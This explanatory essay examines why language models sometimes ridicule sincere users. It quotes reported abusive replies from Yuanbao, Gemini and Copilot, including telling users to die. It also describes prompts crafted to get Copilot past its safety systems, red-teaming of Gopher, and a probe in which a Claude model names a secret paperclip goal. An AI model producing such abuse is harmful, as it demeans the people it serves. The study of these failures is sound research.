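# Why language models sometimes answer a sincere request with ridicule

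## How a helpful system comes to insult the person asking

A hostile continuation is a language model's reply that ridicules or abuses someone whose request was sincere and civil. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and it learns to do this from an enormous collection of human writing, much of it from the web. Companies train these models further to act as assistants, which are usually courteous. There are a handful of public cases of hostile replies, and the evidence for most of them is a user's screenshots and the company's own account of what happened.

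### Reported cases

The best-documented case involves Yuanbao, an assistant that the Chinese company Tencent has built into its messaging app, WeChat. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1382* dates the case to 2 January 2026. A user called Jianghan asked for help fixing an emoji feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks. Yuanbao called the request "stupid", told the user to "get lost" and suggested using a plugin instead, according to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) translated a longer passage, in which Yuanbao asked why the user was so annoying and accused him of wasting other people's time every day. Jianghan posted screenshots and a screen recording on the social platform RedNote, and reported two such replies within two hours.

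Tencent replied under the post the next day, apologising and blaming "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output", as quoted in The Star's *It's HAL out there*. The company said it had checked its logs and found that the user had done nothing to trigger the replies and that no employee had written them. Some Chinese commenters had suspected that a person wrote them. Both findings depend on Tencent's reading of its own records, but the one that clears the user is somewhat credible, since blaming him would have been an easier defence. TechNode attributed the screenshots to several users, whereas the other outlets trace the story to Jianghan alone. Li also reports an analyst's guess, offered without evidence, that the model had picked up offensive language from programmers' notes in its training data.

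A second report followed in February. A lawyer in Xi'an uploaded a photograph of himself and asked Yuanbao for a New Year greeting image to suit his profession. He gave about five instructions, and the early images were disappointing but normal. In the last one, an obscenity about his mother replaced the wish for a smooth career, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026). The lawyer said he had used no prohibited words. Asia Business Daily's *Profanity Instead of New Year Greetings* adds that he had expressed dissatisfaction with the design. That makes the exchange slightly less calm than the January one, but complaining about a picture is not abuse. Tencent's explanation was narrower this time, attributing the fault to how the model handled a conversation of several turns.

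Another Chinese product, the accounting app Feiya, drew complaints that spring. A user logged buying clothes for their father, and the app compared them to funeral clothes. The company apologised and cited a flaw in the model. This account comes from the OECD's *AI Accounting App Issues Offensive Comments, Causing User Distress* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the basic event.

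The harshest known message came earlier, in November 2024, when Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for homework on the difficulties facing ageing adults. Gemini addressed him as "human", called him "a burden on society" and ended by asking him to die. Google told CBS News, in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. That description fits poorly, because the message is fluent English and its ten short sentences, five of which open with the same three words, keep to a single theme. Some Reddit users suspected that Reddy had manipulated the system. He denied provoking it, and Google did not answer CBS's questions about whether such manipulation was possible.

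News stories of this kind can't show how often this happens, because they start with whatever a user chose to post. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports a rate for a cruder system, a chatbot based on DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and had learned only to continue text. The researchers turned it into a chatbot by placing a short script before every conversation. The script described Gopher as "respectful, polite and inclusive" and showed it answering a user's questions in that manner. They then used a different prompt to have Gopher write half a million questions like those a person might ask a new acquaintance. A smaller model, which they had trained to recognise offensive dialogue, judged the chatbot's replies.

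In all, 18,444 replies (3.7 per cent) were marked as offensive. About five in six of these answered inoffensive questions, which amounts to 3.1 per cent of all cases. But by the same figures, roughly a quarter of offensive questions drew an offensive reply, compared with about 3 per cent of inoffensive ones.

It is harder to say how much of this was ridicule of the person asking, because the classifier's category also included sexual remarks, jokes about dyslexic people and fantasies of destroying humanity. Still, "an idiot" and "stupid questions" were among the hundred phrases most reliably associated with an offensive classification. When asked how it felt on first hearing of a project, Gopher replied that nothing was more humiliating than failing to answer "a stupid human". At least some of the offensive material was copied from the training text, where Perez and colleagues found one of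 the dyslexia jokes 546 times. The 3.7 per cent figure is an estimate, since the classifier was right on only 84.5 per cent of human-labelled test conversations. A model wrote the questions, so none of them was a sincere request for help.

The same reservation applies to the exchange in which Gopher called the other speaker, also a model, dumb for saying it had barely studied for some tests because they were too easy. Gopher later threatened to report it to the dean for disrupting class. The classifier labelled most of Gopher's turns offensive and none of the other speaker's, but in most of their dialogue experiments Perez and colleagues had set up that speaker to provoke offensive replies by subtle means. Gopher's replies had also drifted far from the script of an AI assistant, since a threat to report someone to the dean is more like something a teacher or fellow student would say.

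Perez and colleagues used each of four methods to generate 4,000 dialogues, with up to eight turns per speaker. Under every method, the longer a run of offensive replies had lasted, the more likely the next reply was to be offensive too. This correlation does not show that the earlier insults led to the later ones, because some dialogues may have settled on a subject that would have drawn offence at every turn. However, the way language models produce text gives a reason to expect the earlier insults to play a part.

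### How a model writes a reply

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. Software splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model estimates how likely every possible token is to come next, given all the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This objective does not favour kindness, because a model scores as well for accurately predicting a quarrel on a forum as for accurately predicting an encyclopaedia entry.

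A model uses the same predictions to write. It computes the probabilities for the next token, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model predicts again from the longer text. This is called sampling, and developers usually restrict it. In nucleus sampling, which Perez and colleagues used, the program picks only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a set total, which was 80 per cent for the Gopher chatbot. Lowering the "temperature", another common setting, makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be picked.

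Because the model chooses its words partly at random, the same request can receive a courteous answer many thousands of times and an insult once. Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao each day. At ten million conversations a day, a reply with a probability of one in ten million would appear about once a day. Tencent's phrase "low-probability anomaly" could therefore mean either a tiny chance of an insult in every conversation or a substantial chance in a few unusual ones. The second is the better guess if Yuanbao uses something like nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. An insult would then appear only if each of its words was reasonably likely given the text before it.

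A language model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written. Once it writes an insult, more insults become likelier, because the insult is evidence about what sort of text this is. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes the same effect in modern assistants, where one reply that is out of character for a helpful assistant raises the chance of another. The Gopher correlation alone could not establish this causal route.

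A base model, which has been through pretraining alone, continues the text it is given, even when that text is a question. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common in its training text. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) reports a more striking example. Given the single line "List three causes of World War I.", the base version of Ministral-3-8B, a small model from Mistral, continued it as a page from a homework-help website, with the names and ID numbers of two users, timestamps from November 2013 and a heading for one answer. The temperature was 0.1, which keeps the output close to the most probable continuation, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

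The prompt didn't mention a website, but the model inferred one from a single line of text, along with the kind of people who would post there. People on homework sites mostly answer each other civilly, while people on some other sites jeer. Yuanbao's complaint about wasting "other people's time" sounds like something a forum regular would write, since an assistant has no other people waiting. This is only weak evidence that the model was imitating a forum, because a model that learned all its language from people would probably insult someone the way a person does, whatever the cause.

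A base model will answer questions if the prompt lays out a conversation, with one label for the user's turns and another for the assistant's. Gopher's script worked this way, and nothing else kept the chatbot in its polite role. But public assistants such as Yuanbao and Gemini also go through post-training, the later stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects dialogues with good assistant replies, often written by people, and trains the model to predict those replies token by token, much as in pretraining. After this the model treats a prompt as an instruction. SFT does not teach the model to rank one acceptable answer above another, so developers also train it on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to a prompt and raters choose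 the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices, and an algorithm then makes the first model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI published an early version of this procedure in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, using rankings from 40 contractors.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses pairs of answers, but without the reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against the probabilities the model assigned before this stage. All these methods aim to teach the model an assistant persona, the helpful character it voices in its replies. A persona here is any character with typical traits and ways of speaking that a model can imitate because it learned to predict such characters in text.

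The training stages after pretraining all adjust the parameters it produced. They train the model on particular examples, so they may not correct rare behaviour directly. If an insult to a civil user is so improbable that it never appears among the answers raters compare, no rater marks it down, and it becomes less likely only to the extent that what the model learns from other answers carries over.

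### What counts as a hostile continuation

The definition requires the request to be sincere and civil, and much of what people type to chatbots is neither. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted their chatbot. A screenshot that shows only the assistant's last message is therefore weak evidence that it ridiculed a sincere request.

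The definition excludes replies to users who are abusing or baiting the system. In a clip that circulated in October 2026, an AI job interviewer called a candidate's answers "pathetic" and a waste of its time, but the candidate was deliberately speaking gibberish. Creative Good's *AI bots have begun showing their contempt for humans*, a commentator's newsletter, treats the outburst as contempt that companies deliberately programmed, but gives no evidence of this. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was baited on a larger scale in 2016, when hostile users goaded it into racist posts.

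Requested sarcasm is also excluded, since a user who asks for a mocking review of a poem gets what they wanted. Such requests can be indirect, as when a message casts the model as a tyrant. In February 2024, users found that Microsoft's Copilot would threaten them with torture if they addressed it as "SupremacyAGI", an entity the law supposedly required them to worship.

A reply is an insult only if it targets the person asking. A refusal withholds help but need not demean anyone. In the Tom's Hardware forum thread *AI tool tells user to learn coding*, the tool declined to write its user's program, which was unhelpful and perhaps condescending, but not insulting. Blunt correction, such as "This function will fail on an empty list", criticises the work. "Only an idiot would write this" is abuse, even if the function does fail. Swearing by itself is a poor test. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started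 dropping unexpected f-bombs*, from August 2026, describes unprompted obscenity about a character in an animated series, which did not insult the user.

Some cases are borderline. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told someone who disputed its accuracy that they had "not been a good user", according to Inquirer Business' *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy*. The chatbot was judging the person, which goes beyond correction, but the reproach was mild and came during an argument. Yuanbao's "stupid" referred to the request and might pass for very rude criticism on its own, but "get lost" could not.

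### Three explanations

There are three possible explanations for such replies, and more than one may apply to a given case. One is that the model is continuing the conversation as if it were a web page where one person asks for help and another mocks them. An insult is a likely continuation of such a page, and it becomes more likely the more closely the conversation resembles one. Another is that training selects one character, the assistant, from the many a model can imitate, and the insult comes from a different character. The third is that the reply is a malfunction with some other cause, such as a sampling fault or a stray instruction in the model's input.

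## The view that the model is continuing a kind of web page

If the model is continuing a kind of web page, it can give a hostile reply without malfunctioning or bearing ill will. People who hold this view call the model a simulator, a system that can produce the words of many speakers without being any of them.

### The case for the simulator account

The name comes from "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, posted in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The essay compares a model to the laws of physics, which govern both a rock and a person with a plan but have no plan of their own. A model likewise determines how a text continues, while any goals or feelings in the text belong to its characters. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that models such as GPT are not agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions,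 which were the forms earlier writers on AI safety had expected a powerful AI to take.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explained why training should produce such a system. A model never observes the people who wrote its training text, but their beliefs and aims shape what they write. A model that can infer these from the first half of a document will predict the second half better.

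Andreas tested this with a made-up encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Each article was a list of ten statements by one unidentified author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles. The articles it then generated contradicted one another, but 64 per cent of them drew on only one of the two consistent sets of beliefs. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one consistent type, it generated that type of statement 89 per cent of the time.

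Andreas also describes an older experiment that comes closer to hostility. Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted whether the rating was positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value. The unfavourable reviews criticised products, not people asking for help, but the network had learned from prediction alone to recognise an author's attitude and continue in it.

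*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie and Liang, 2021) gives a mathematical version of this view. In its idealised training text, a hidden concept runs through each document, and a model must infer that concept to make coherent predictions. Large models can infer quite specific things. Understanding AI gave 143 words of a recent article to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which predates the article. The model correctly named the author but imitated his style poorly when it tried to continue the piece.

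*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots. A script like Gopher's describes the chatbot's character only briefly, so the conversation soon adds to the description and can override it. A user may therefore unintentionally lead the chatbot to play a different character.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's choice of character to a game of 20 questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot only produces answers that fit the earlier ones, and if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, the chatbot never commits to one character, because many fit the conversation so far and each new word only rules some of them out. If this is right, an insult does not reveal an attitude hidden behind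 earlier politeness. Shanahan and colleagues write that a base model has no "true authentic voice", but they limit the argument to base models and say it is unclear how later training affects it.

### Three kinds of text that pair a request with ridicule

Suppose someone writes, "My emoji menu has stopped responding when I double-click. Can anyone help?" On an unfriendly forum, the next thing on the page may be a reply insulting the person who asked. Or somebody else may have copied the request onto a page for mocking such questions, where people ridicule the person who asked to amuse other readers, and call them "this guy". Or a humorist may have invented the request. It would then probably become more absurd as it goes on, and a cruel answer may be part of the joke.

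All of these texts can begin with the same words, because quotation copies a sincere request and parody imitates one. The clues that distinguish them, such as the name of the site or the heading of the page, are mostly outside the request. Human readers see these clues, but they are often missing from the text a model receives. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that standard pretraining treats documents from all sources alike. Jokes about Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and biographies of him reach the model without a label. The model then has to spread its predictions over every kind of page that might contain the opening words.

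The kind of page should affect the form of the insult. Yuanbao addressed its user directly when it told him to "get lost", which fits a hostile forum reply better than a page that mocks a quoted request. This is weak evidence, since a model trained to address its user might well turn third-person mockery into the second person. A model may also continue a strange or melodramatic request as parody even when the user is sincere, because it has only the text to go on.

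Some evidence suggests that models learn how people in online threads respond to one another, as well as the words they use. *Just Say No* (2021), a study of Reddit conversations, found that users agreed with 41.62 per cent of offensive comments but only 12.89 per cent of safe ones. It also tested GPT-3 and a chatbot trained on Reddit threads, and found a weaker form of the same tendency. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. They were less offensive overall than the human users, with GPT-3 giving 389 offensive replies out of 2,000 and the other chatbot 179. The study did not look specifically at people asking for help.

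### The account as a formula

The simulator account can take the form of a weighted average:

P(reply | text) = Σₖ P(k | text) × P(reply | k, text)

Here k is a kind of thread. P(k | text) is the probability that the text so far comes from that kind of thread, and P(reply | k, text) is the probability of the reply in such a thread. The sum runs over all kinds, and statisticians call it a mixture. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use the same formula with the writer's emotions, beliefs and goals in place of the kind of thread. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a version with two components, one well behaved and one ill behaved, and proves that a prompt can change their weights.

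To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that 2 per cent of threads that open with a request are mocking threads, and that 60 per cent of replies in these are hostile, compared with 1 per cent in all other threads. The chance that the first reply is hostile is then 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.2 per cent. Mocking threads account for more than half of that figure, even though they are rare.

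Suppose the request contains a cue, perhaps one as innocent as an apology for asking a stupid question, that is 20 times as likely to appear in mocking threads as elsewhere. The odds that the thread is a mocking one rise from 2:98 to 40:98, a probability of 29 per cent, and the chance of a hostile reply rises to about 18 per cent. A hostile reply is stronger evidence than the cue because it is 60 times as likely in a mocking thread as elsewhere. Without the cue, one such reply raises the odds to 120:98 and the chance that the next reply is hostile to about 33 per cent.

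| Text so far | Chance that the thread is mocking | Chance that the next reply is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 2% | 2.2% |
| Request with the cue | 29% | 18% |
| Request, then one courteous reply | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Request, then one hostile reply | 55% | 33% |
| Request, then two hostile replies | 99% | 59% |

The example assumes that replies in the same kind of thread are independent, which is unrealistic because people answer insults with insults. Even so, as in the reported cases, a civil request occasionally draws abuse, and abuse tends to continue once it has started.

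A model might instead settle on the most likely kind of thread and ignore the others, a possibility that *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises for hidden concepts in general. With the numbers above, the chance of a hostile reply would then stay at 1 per cent despite the cue, because a mocking thread would still be less likely than not. After one hostile reply, the chance would jump to 60 per cent. Cues in a civil request would have no effect until they made a mocking thread the most likely kind, whereas under averaging they would raise the risk gradually. Telling selection from averaging would take many trials with the same request.

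### How one lapse leads to others

In February 2024, a Reddit user told Microsoft's Copilot that they had post-traumatic stress disorder and asked it not to use emojis, which would cause them "extreme pain". Copilot agreed, used one anyway and apologised. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reports that it then did the same thing three more times and told the user, "I don't care if you live or die." In the full exchange, Copilot's apologies grow more desperate until it says it was just kidding, and by the end it calls the user its toy and its slave.

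On the simulator account, the emojis changed the kind of text the model was continuing. The conversation now included a speaker who knew that emojis hurt the other person and kept using them. A careless helper might do that once, but someone who does it four times is more likely to be a tormentor. The later abuse is consistent with the earlier lapses because it is what a tormentor would write.

The user's message contained emojis and warned that seeing three of them would be fatal, so it reads more like the set-up of a joke than a sincere request. Microsoft said that people had deliberately crafted prompts of this kind to get past its safety systems. The exchange therefore falls outside the definition of a hostile continuation, but it still shows how a model's own output can change the course of a conversation.

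In *‘Take this as a threat’ — Copilot is getting unhinged again*, a reporter for the technology site Digital Trends describes trying versions of the prompt 20 or more times in Copilot's Creative mode, which uses a lot of emojis. The reply "spiraled downward" whenever an emoji appeared at the end of the first paragraph, and nothing went wrong otherwise. Requests to avoid commas, or to use only exclamation marks, caused little trouble.

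This comes close to an experiment, because chance played a large part in whether the first emoji appeared. But the reporter didn't say how often each outcome occurred, and when Copilot avoided emojis it also ended the conversation, which left less text in which anything could go wrong. He also found that a milder prompt, which mentioned only "great distress", led to repeated apologies instead of threats. The lapse alone was apparently not enough to produce threats, and the melodramatic wording of the original prompt probably contributed.

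Davalos and Bass report another exchange that fits the account less well. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked Copilot whether he should end his life. Copilot began by saying that he had a lot to live for, then wrote "Or maybe I'm wrong" and suggested that he might not be a worthy person. Fraser denied using any trick. In the worked example, a courteous start makes hostility less likely, but here Copilot turned hostile after a courteous start. A supporter of the account could reply that the model was continuing a story in which the kindness was false, but nothing in the reported opening pointed to such a story, so this would explain the exchange only after the fact.

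An arithmetic experiment gives better evidence that a model's earlier output affects what it writes next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as more words came in. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Because the researchers controlled the errors, the result shows that the earlier errors caused the drop in accuracy, whereas the Gopher dialogues showed only a correlation.

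Larger models were no less prone to this, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, were not affected. Reasoning first might also help an assistant recover from a rude sentence, though the result may not carry over to insults, because an insult reveals much more about a speaker's character than a wrong sum does.

Two further studies examined how mistakes persist. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models often repeated wrong answers already in the conversation, and that seeing earlier answers made them more confident even when those answers were wrong. The researchers had picked the mistakes at random, so these were not simply errors the models would have made anyway. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models partly recovered after correctly identifying an earlier draft as wrong, but GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, still did much worse than it did without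 the draft. Similarly, Copilot apologized for each emoji, calling it a mistake, and then used another.

### Tests of the account

If a model responds to the kind of page it seems to be continuing, changing the apparent page should change how hostile its output is. Gao and colleagues tested this by placing the address en.wikipedia.org before the text a model was to write. They sampled 4,096 passages and used an automatic classifier to score their toxicity, meaning how rude, abusive or hateful they were. The address lowered the average score even for a model with standard pretraining. The effect was larger for a model trained mostly with a web address in front of each document.

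This is the most direct evidence for the account, because the address made the text less toxic without any mention of manners or a speaker. However, the passages were free-standing text rather than replies to people asking for help. Page cues also had little influence on the standard model in a different test. When Gao and colleagues invented a suitable web address for each of a set of question-answering tasks, the model's average score rose only from 55.7 to 55.8.

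Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the mixture formula with two hidden concepts, a given persona (such as a psychopath or a narcissist) and its absence. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, up to 128 examples of the persona agreeing or disagreeing with statements, then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question as the persona would. That probability rose slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off, as one would expect if the model were weighing evidence between two possibilities. Across five personas, their equation's predictions on held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

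The fit is impressive, but the test was narrow. The answers were only "yes" or "no", and the researchers fitted four adjustable quantities to averages over many prompts. Each extra example in the test counted for less than the one before, but the worked example multiplies the odds by 60 for every hostile reply. It therefore probably exaggerates how quickly the odds would grow over a long run of insults. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a model carries out such an inference internally.

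A good fit cannot settle that question, because the formula follows from the rules of probability and would be true of the training text however its threads were sorted into kinds. A model that predicts the text well will therefore behave roughly as the formula describes, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to a kind of thread. The encyclopaedia and review experiments did find such a correspondence, but in small networks trained on simple text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still calls it a hypothesis that models learn to simulate the personas in their training text.

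The account also fits base models better than the assistants that people use. Kang and colleagues had models write the next human turn in Reddit threads and in conversations with chatbots. They compared the results with what people had written, on a scale where 1 means the two are indistinguishable. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, while post-trained versions of the same models scored substantially lower. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that post-training makes a model's personality largely independent of the context. If so, a cue that suggests a mocking thread should have much less effect on Yuanbao or Gemini than on a base model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the post-trained models, which were trained to write as assistants but had to imitate users. Different experiments would be needed to show whether they can still continue a raw web page in a hostile voice.

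The most serious weakness of this view is that it could explain any insult, because a model can write in any voice. Yuanbao sounded like an irritable forum regular. Gemini, which addressed its user as "human" and told him to die, sounded more like the murderous computer of science fiction, a character that Shanahan and colleagues mention as familiar in training text. The view fits both cases, but it would fit a reply that sounded like a sarcastic schoolteacher equally well. Using it to predict anything would require knowing how common each kind of text is in the training data and how often requests in that kind of text meet with ridicule.

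In the worked example, if mocking threads made up 0.2 per cent of the total instead of 2 per cent, the chance of a hostile first reply would fall only from 2.2 to 1.1 per cent, but the chance of a second after the first would fall from 33 to about 7 per cent. If there were no mocking threads and 2.2 per cent of replies were hostile everywhere, a first insult would not make a second any likelier. The rate of first insults is therefore weak evidence about whether the account is right, and the rate of repeated insults is stronger evidence. Researchers have measured abuse in web text, but the example requires a narrower figure, the share of threads in which people ridicule a sincere request.

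Even repeated insults would not show that the model is continuing a page. The arithmetic is the same whether k stands for a kind of thread or a character, since a rude character will also insult people more than once. A better test would change the apparent page but keep the speaker the same, for example by giving the same named assistant the same request under the heading of a hostile forum and under the heading of a company help desk.

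## The view that training selects one character among many

Developers use post-training to try to make the model reply as one helpful character, whatever a user asks. If this mostly works, a hostile reply needs a different explanation from a hostile page of text. Either the character has an unpleasant side that training did not rule out, or the model has stopped speaking as that character.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this view. All three authors work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. They credit the idea to janus, Andreas, Shanahan and others, and aim to name it and collect the evidence.

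### What a training example teaches

In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films. When a base model continues a dialogue with a speaker labelled "Assistant", that speaker could be helpful, rude or manipulative. Marks and colleagues describe these possibilities as a probability distribution that post-training revises. They call the resulting character the Assistant and expect its traits to explain much of how an AI product behaves.

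Marks and colleagues predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would give the reply y to the input x. By their rule, training on the pair makes the Assistant more like that character in other situations too. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example giving the number of US states as 38. Marks and colleagues explain in the same way why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people.

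The rule is an informal version of the standard formula for revising odds:

P(c | x, y) / P(d | x, y) = [P(c) / P(d)] × [P(y | x, c) / P(y | x, d)]

Here c and d are two characters the Assistant might turn out to be. P(c) / P(d) is the odds of c against d before the example, and the last ratio compares how likely each would be to give the reply y to the input x.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of the Assistant being contemptuous rather than patient start at 1:99. A user asks how to reverse a list in Python, and the training reply is "Try reading the manual for once." If a contemptuous character is 20 times as likely to write that, the odds rise to 20:99, a probability of about 17 per cent. But if the user had asked for an answer in the style of a grumpy programmer, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, and the odds would barely change.

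Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post by Marks and colleagues, compares a model learning bad behavior that nobody requested to a child learning to bully, and a model learning it on request to a child learning to play a bully in a school play. By the same reasoning, a model could learn to mock poems for users who want that without becoming contemptuous, whereas examples of unrequested mockery would worsen its behavior well beyond poetry. Marks and colleagues test neither prediction.

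The rule may be too easy to apply after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the rule would have seemed to fit even if the model trained on such code had stayed benign. A defender can answer that the rarity of malicious programmers only affects the probability of malice before training. As long as malicious people write insecure code more often than others do, training on it should raise that probability. This is a good answer, but it still relies on someone's judgement of what a reply implies about its writer. The theory would be more convincing if people made those judgements before they saw the results.

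### An Assistant with other traits

Post-training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, so the version the model voices still depends partly on chance and on the conversation. The same model could therefore be patient in nearly every conversation and irritable in a few.

Irritability would not be surprising in a character that the model bases largely on people. According to Marks and colleagues, AI assistants often express emotions, including frustration with users, unless developers train them not to. Gemini models sometimes express extreme distress when they struggle with difficult coding tasks. Assistants also sometimes speak as if they were human. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. A human-like character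 could also complain that a user is wasting other people's time, as Yuanbao did, even if the model was not continuing a forum page.

Because the Assistant is an AI, it can also pick up traits from fictional machines. Marks and colleagues began a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about being careful not to reveal its "secret goal of", and the model completed it with making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, but a machine that pursues paperclips at humanity's expense is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Gemini's message asking Vidhay Reddy to die could have a similar origin. However, the paperclip test practically forced the model to name a sinister goal, whereas Reddy was asking for homework help.

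### When the model stops voicing the Assistant

Marks and colleagues accept that a model does not always stay in character, and they describe two cases in an appendix. In the first, a user asks an assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times, and the output can eventually degenerate into text that resembles pretraining data. In the second, a message consisted only of {prompt}, a placeholder programmers use to mark where a user's text will go. Claude Opus 4.5 answered with many lines of a Python script, including code that sends requests to Anthropic's service.

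This probably happened because Anthropic's dialogue format introduces each turn with a plain-text label. Programs that call Claude can contain the same labels with the placeholder between them, so the whole input looked like part of such a program, and the model continued it. The format normally helps keep a model in character. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without any dialogue format, it produced the closing lines of a notebook file, which holds code and notes, as if the request were text in the file.

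A model could give a hostile reply if a user's message looked like part of a mocking page and the model continued that page. The reported cases do not look like this. A model that continues a page often reproduces other parts of it, as the base version of Ministral did when it supplied user names and timestamps for a homework site. Yuanbao's reported replies contained nothing of the kind, and one of them addressed the request by suggesting a plugin. That fits an ill-mannered Assistant better than a model that had stopped voicing the Assistant. Jianghan's request was also an ordinary one, unlike a bare placeholder or a word repeated hundreds of times.

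### The Assistant Axis

If the Assistant is one character among many, a model's internal activity should differ measurably when it plays another. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looks for this difference in the activations of three post-trained models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

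The researchers instructed each model to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a hive. For each role they wrote five versions of the instruction and combined each version with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. A typical question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. Another model judged how fully each answer expressed the role, and Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that did not. They then averaged the activations over the remaining answers, so that each role became a single point in a space with thousands of dimensions. (Some roles became two points, one for full and one for partial role-play.)

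They next applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The direction of greatest variation was similar in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between any two. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lay towards one end, and consultants, reviewers and evaluators towards the other. When a model answered the same questions in its default character, the Assistant, its activations fell very close to the consultants' end. On the other main directions, the Assistant was somewhere in the middle.

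Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average of all the roles to the Assistant. They also compared the Assistant with 240 traits. In Llama, the traits least like it were edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant, while those most like it included patient, diplomatic and supportive. These lists nearly describe the difference between a mocking reply and a kind one. But in Gemma the least similar traits included poetic and romantic as well as petty, so a model can be far from the Assistant without being unpleasant.

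Steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes, confirmed this. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen the role of a debugger, steered it away from the Assistant and asked its name. It introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it said it prayed to the god of the code. Across the three models, steering away from the Assistant led to invented human lives, invented software identities and mystical prose. Lu and colleagues do not report that steering made the models insult people.

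Lu and colleagues also tested whether models that were far from the Assistant would do more harm. They had the models play each role for one turn, then asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the next one was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Answers near the Assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the Assistant makes bad characters possible, but something else must determine which character replaces it. The test also measured willingness to help with wrongdoing, which is different from contempt for the person asking.

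### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma, using answers that the post-trained version had written, and found nearly identical main directions. This shows that the base model already represents the differences between these characters when it processes their answers, though it does not show what the base model would write unprompted.

The researchers took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each strength of steering. Steering towards the Assistant made the models describe supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, more often and a religious purpose less often. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

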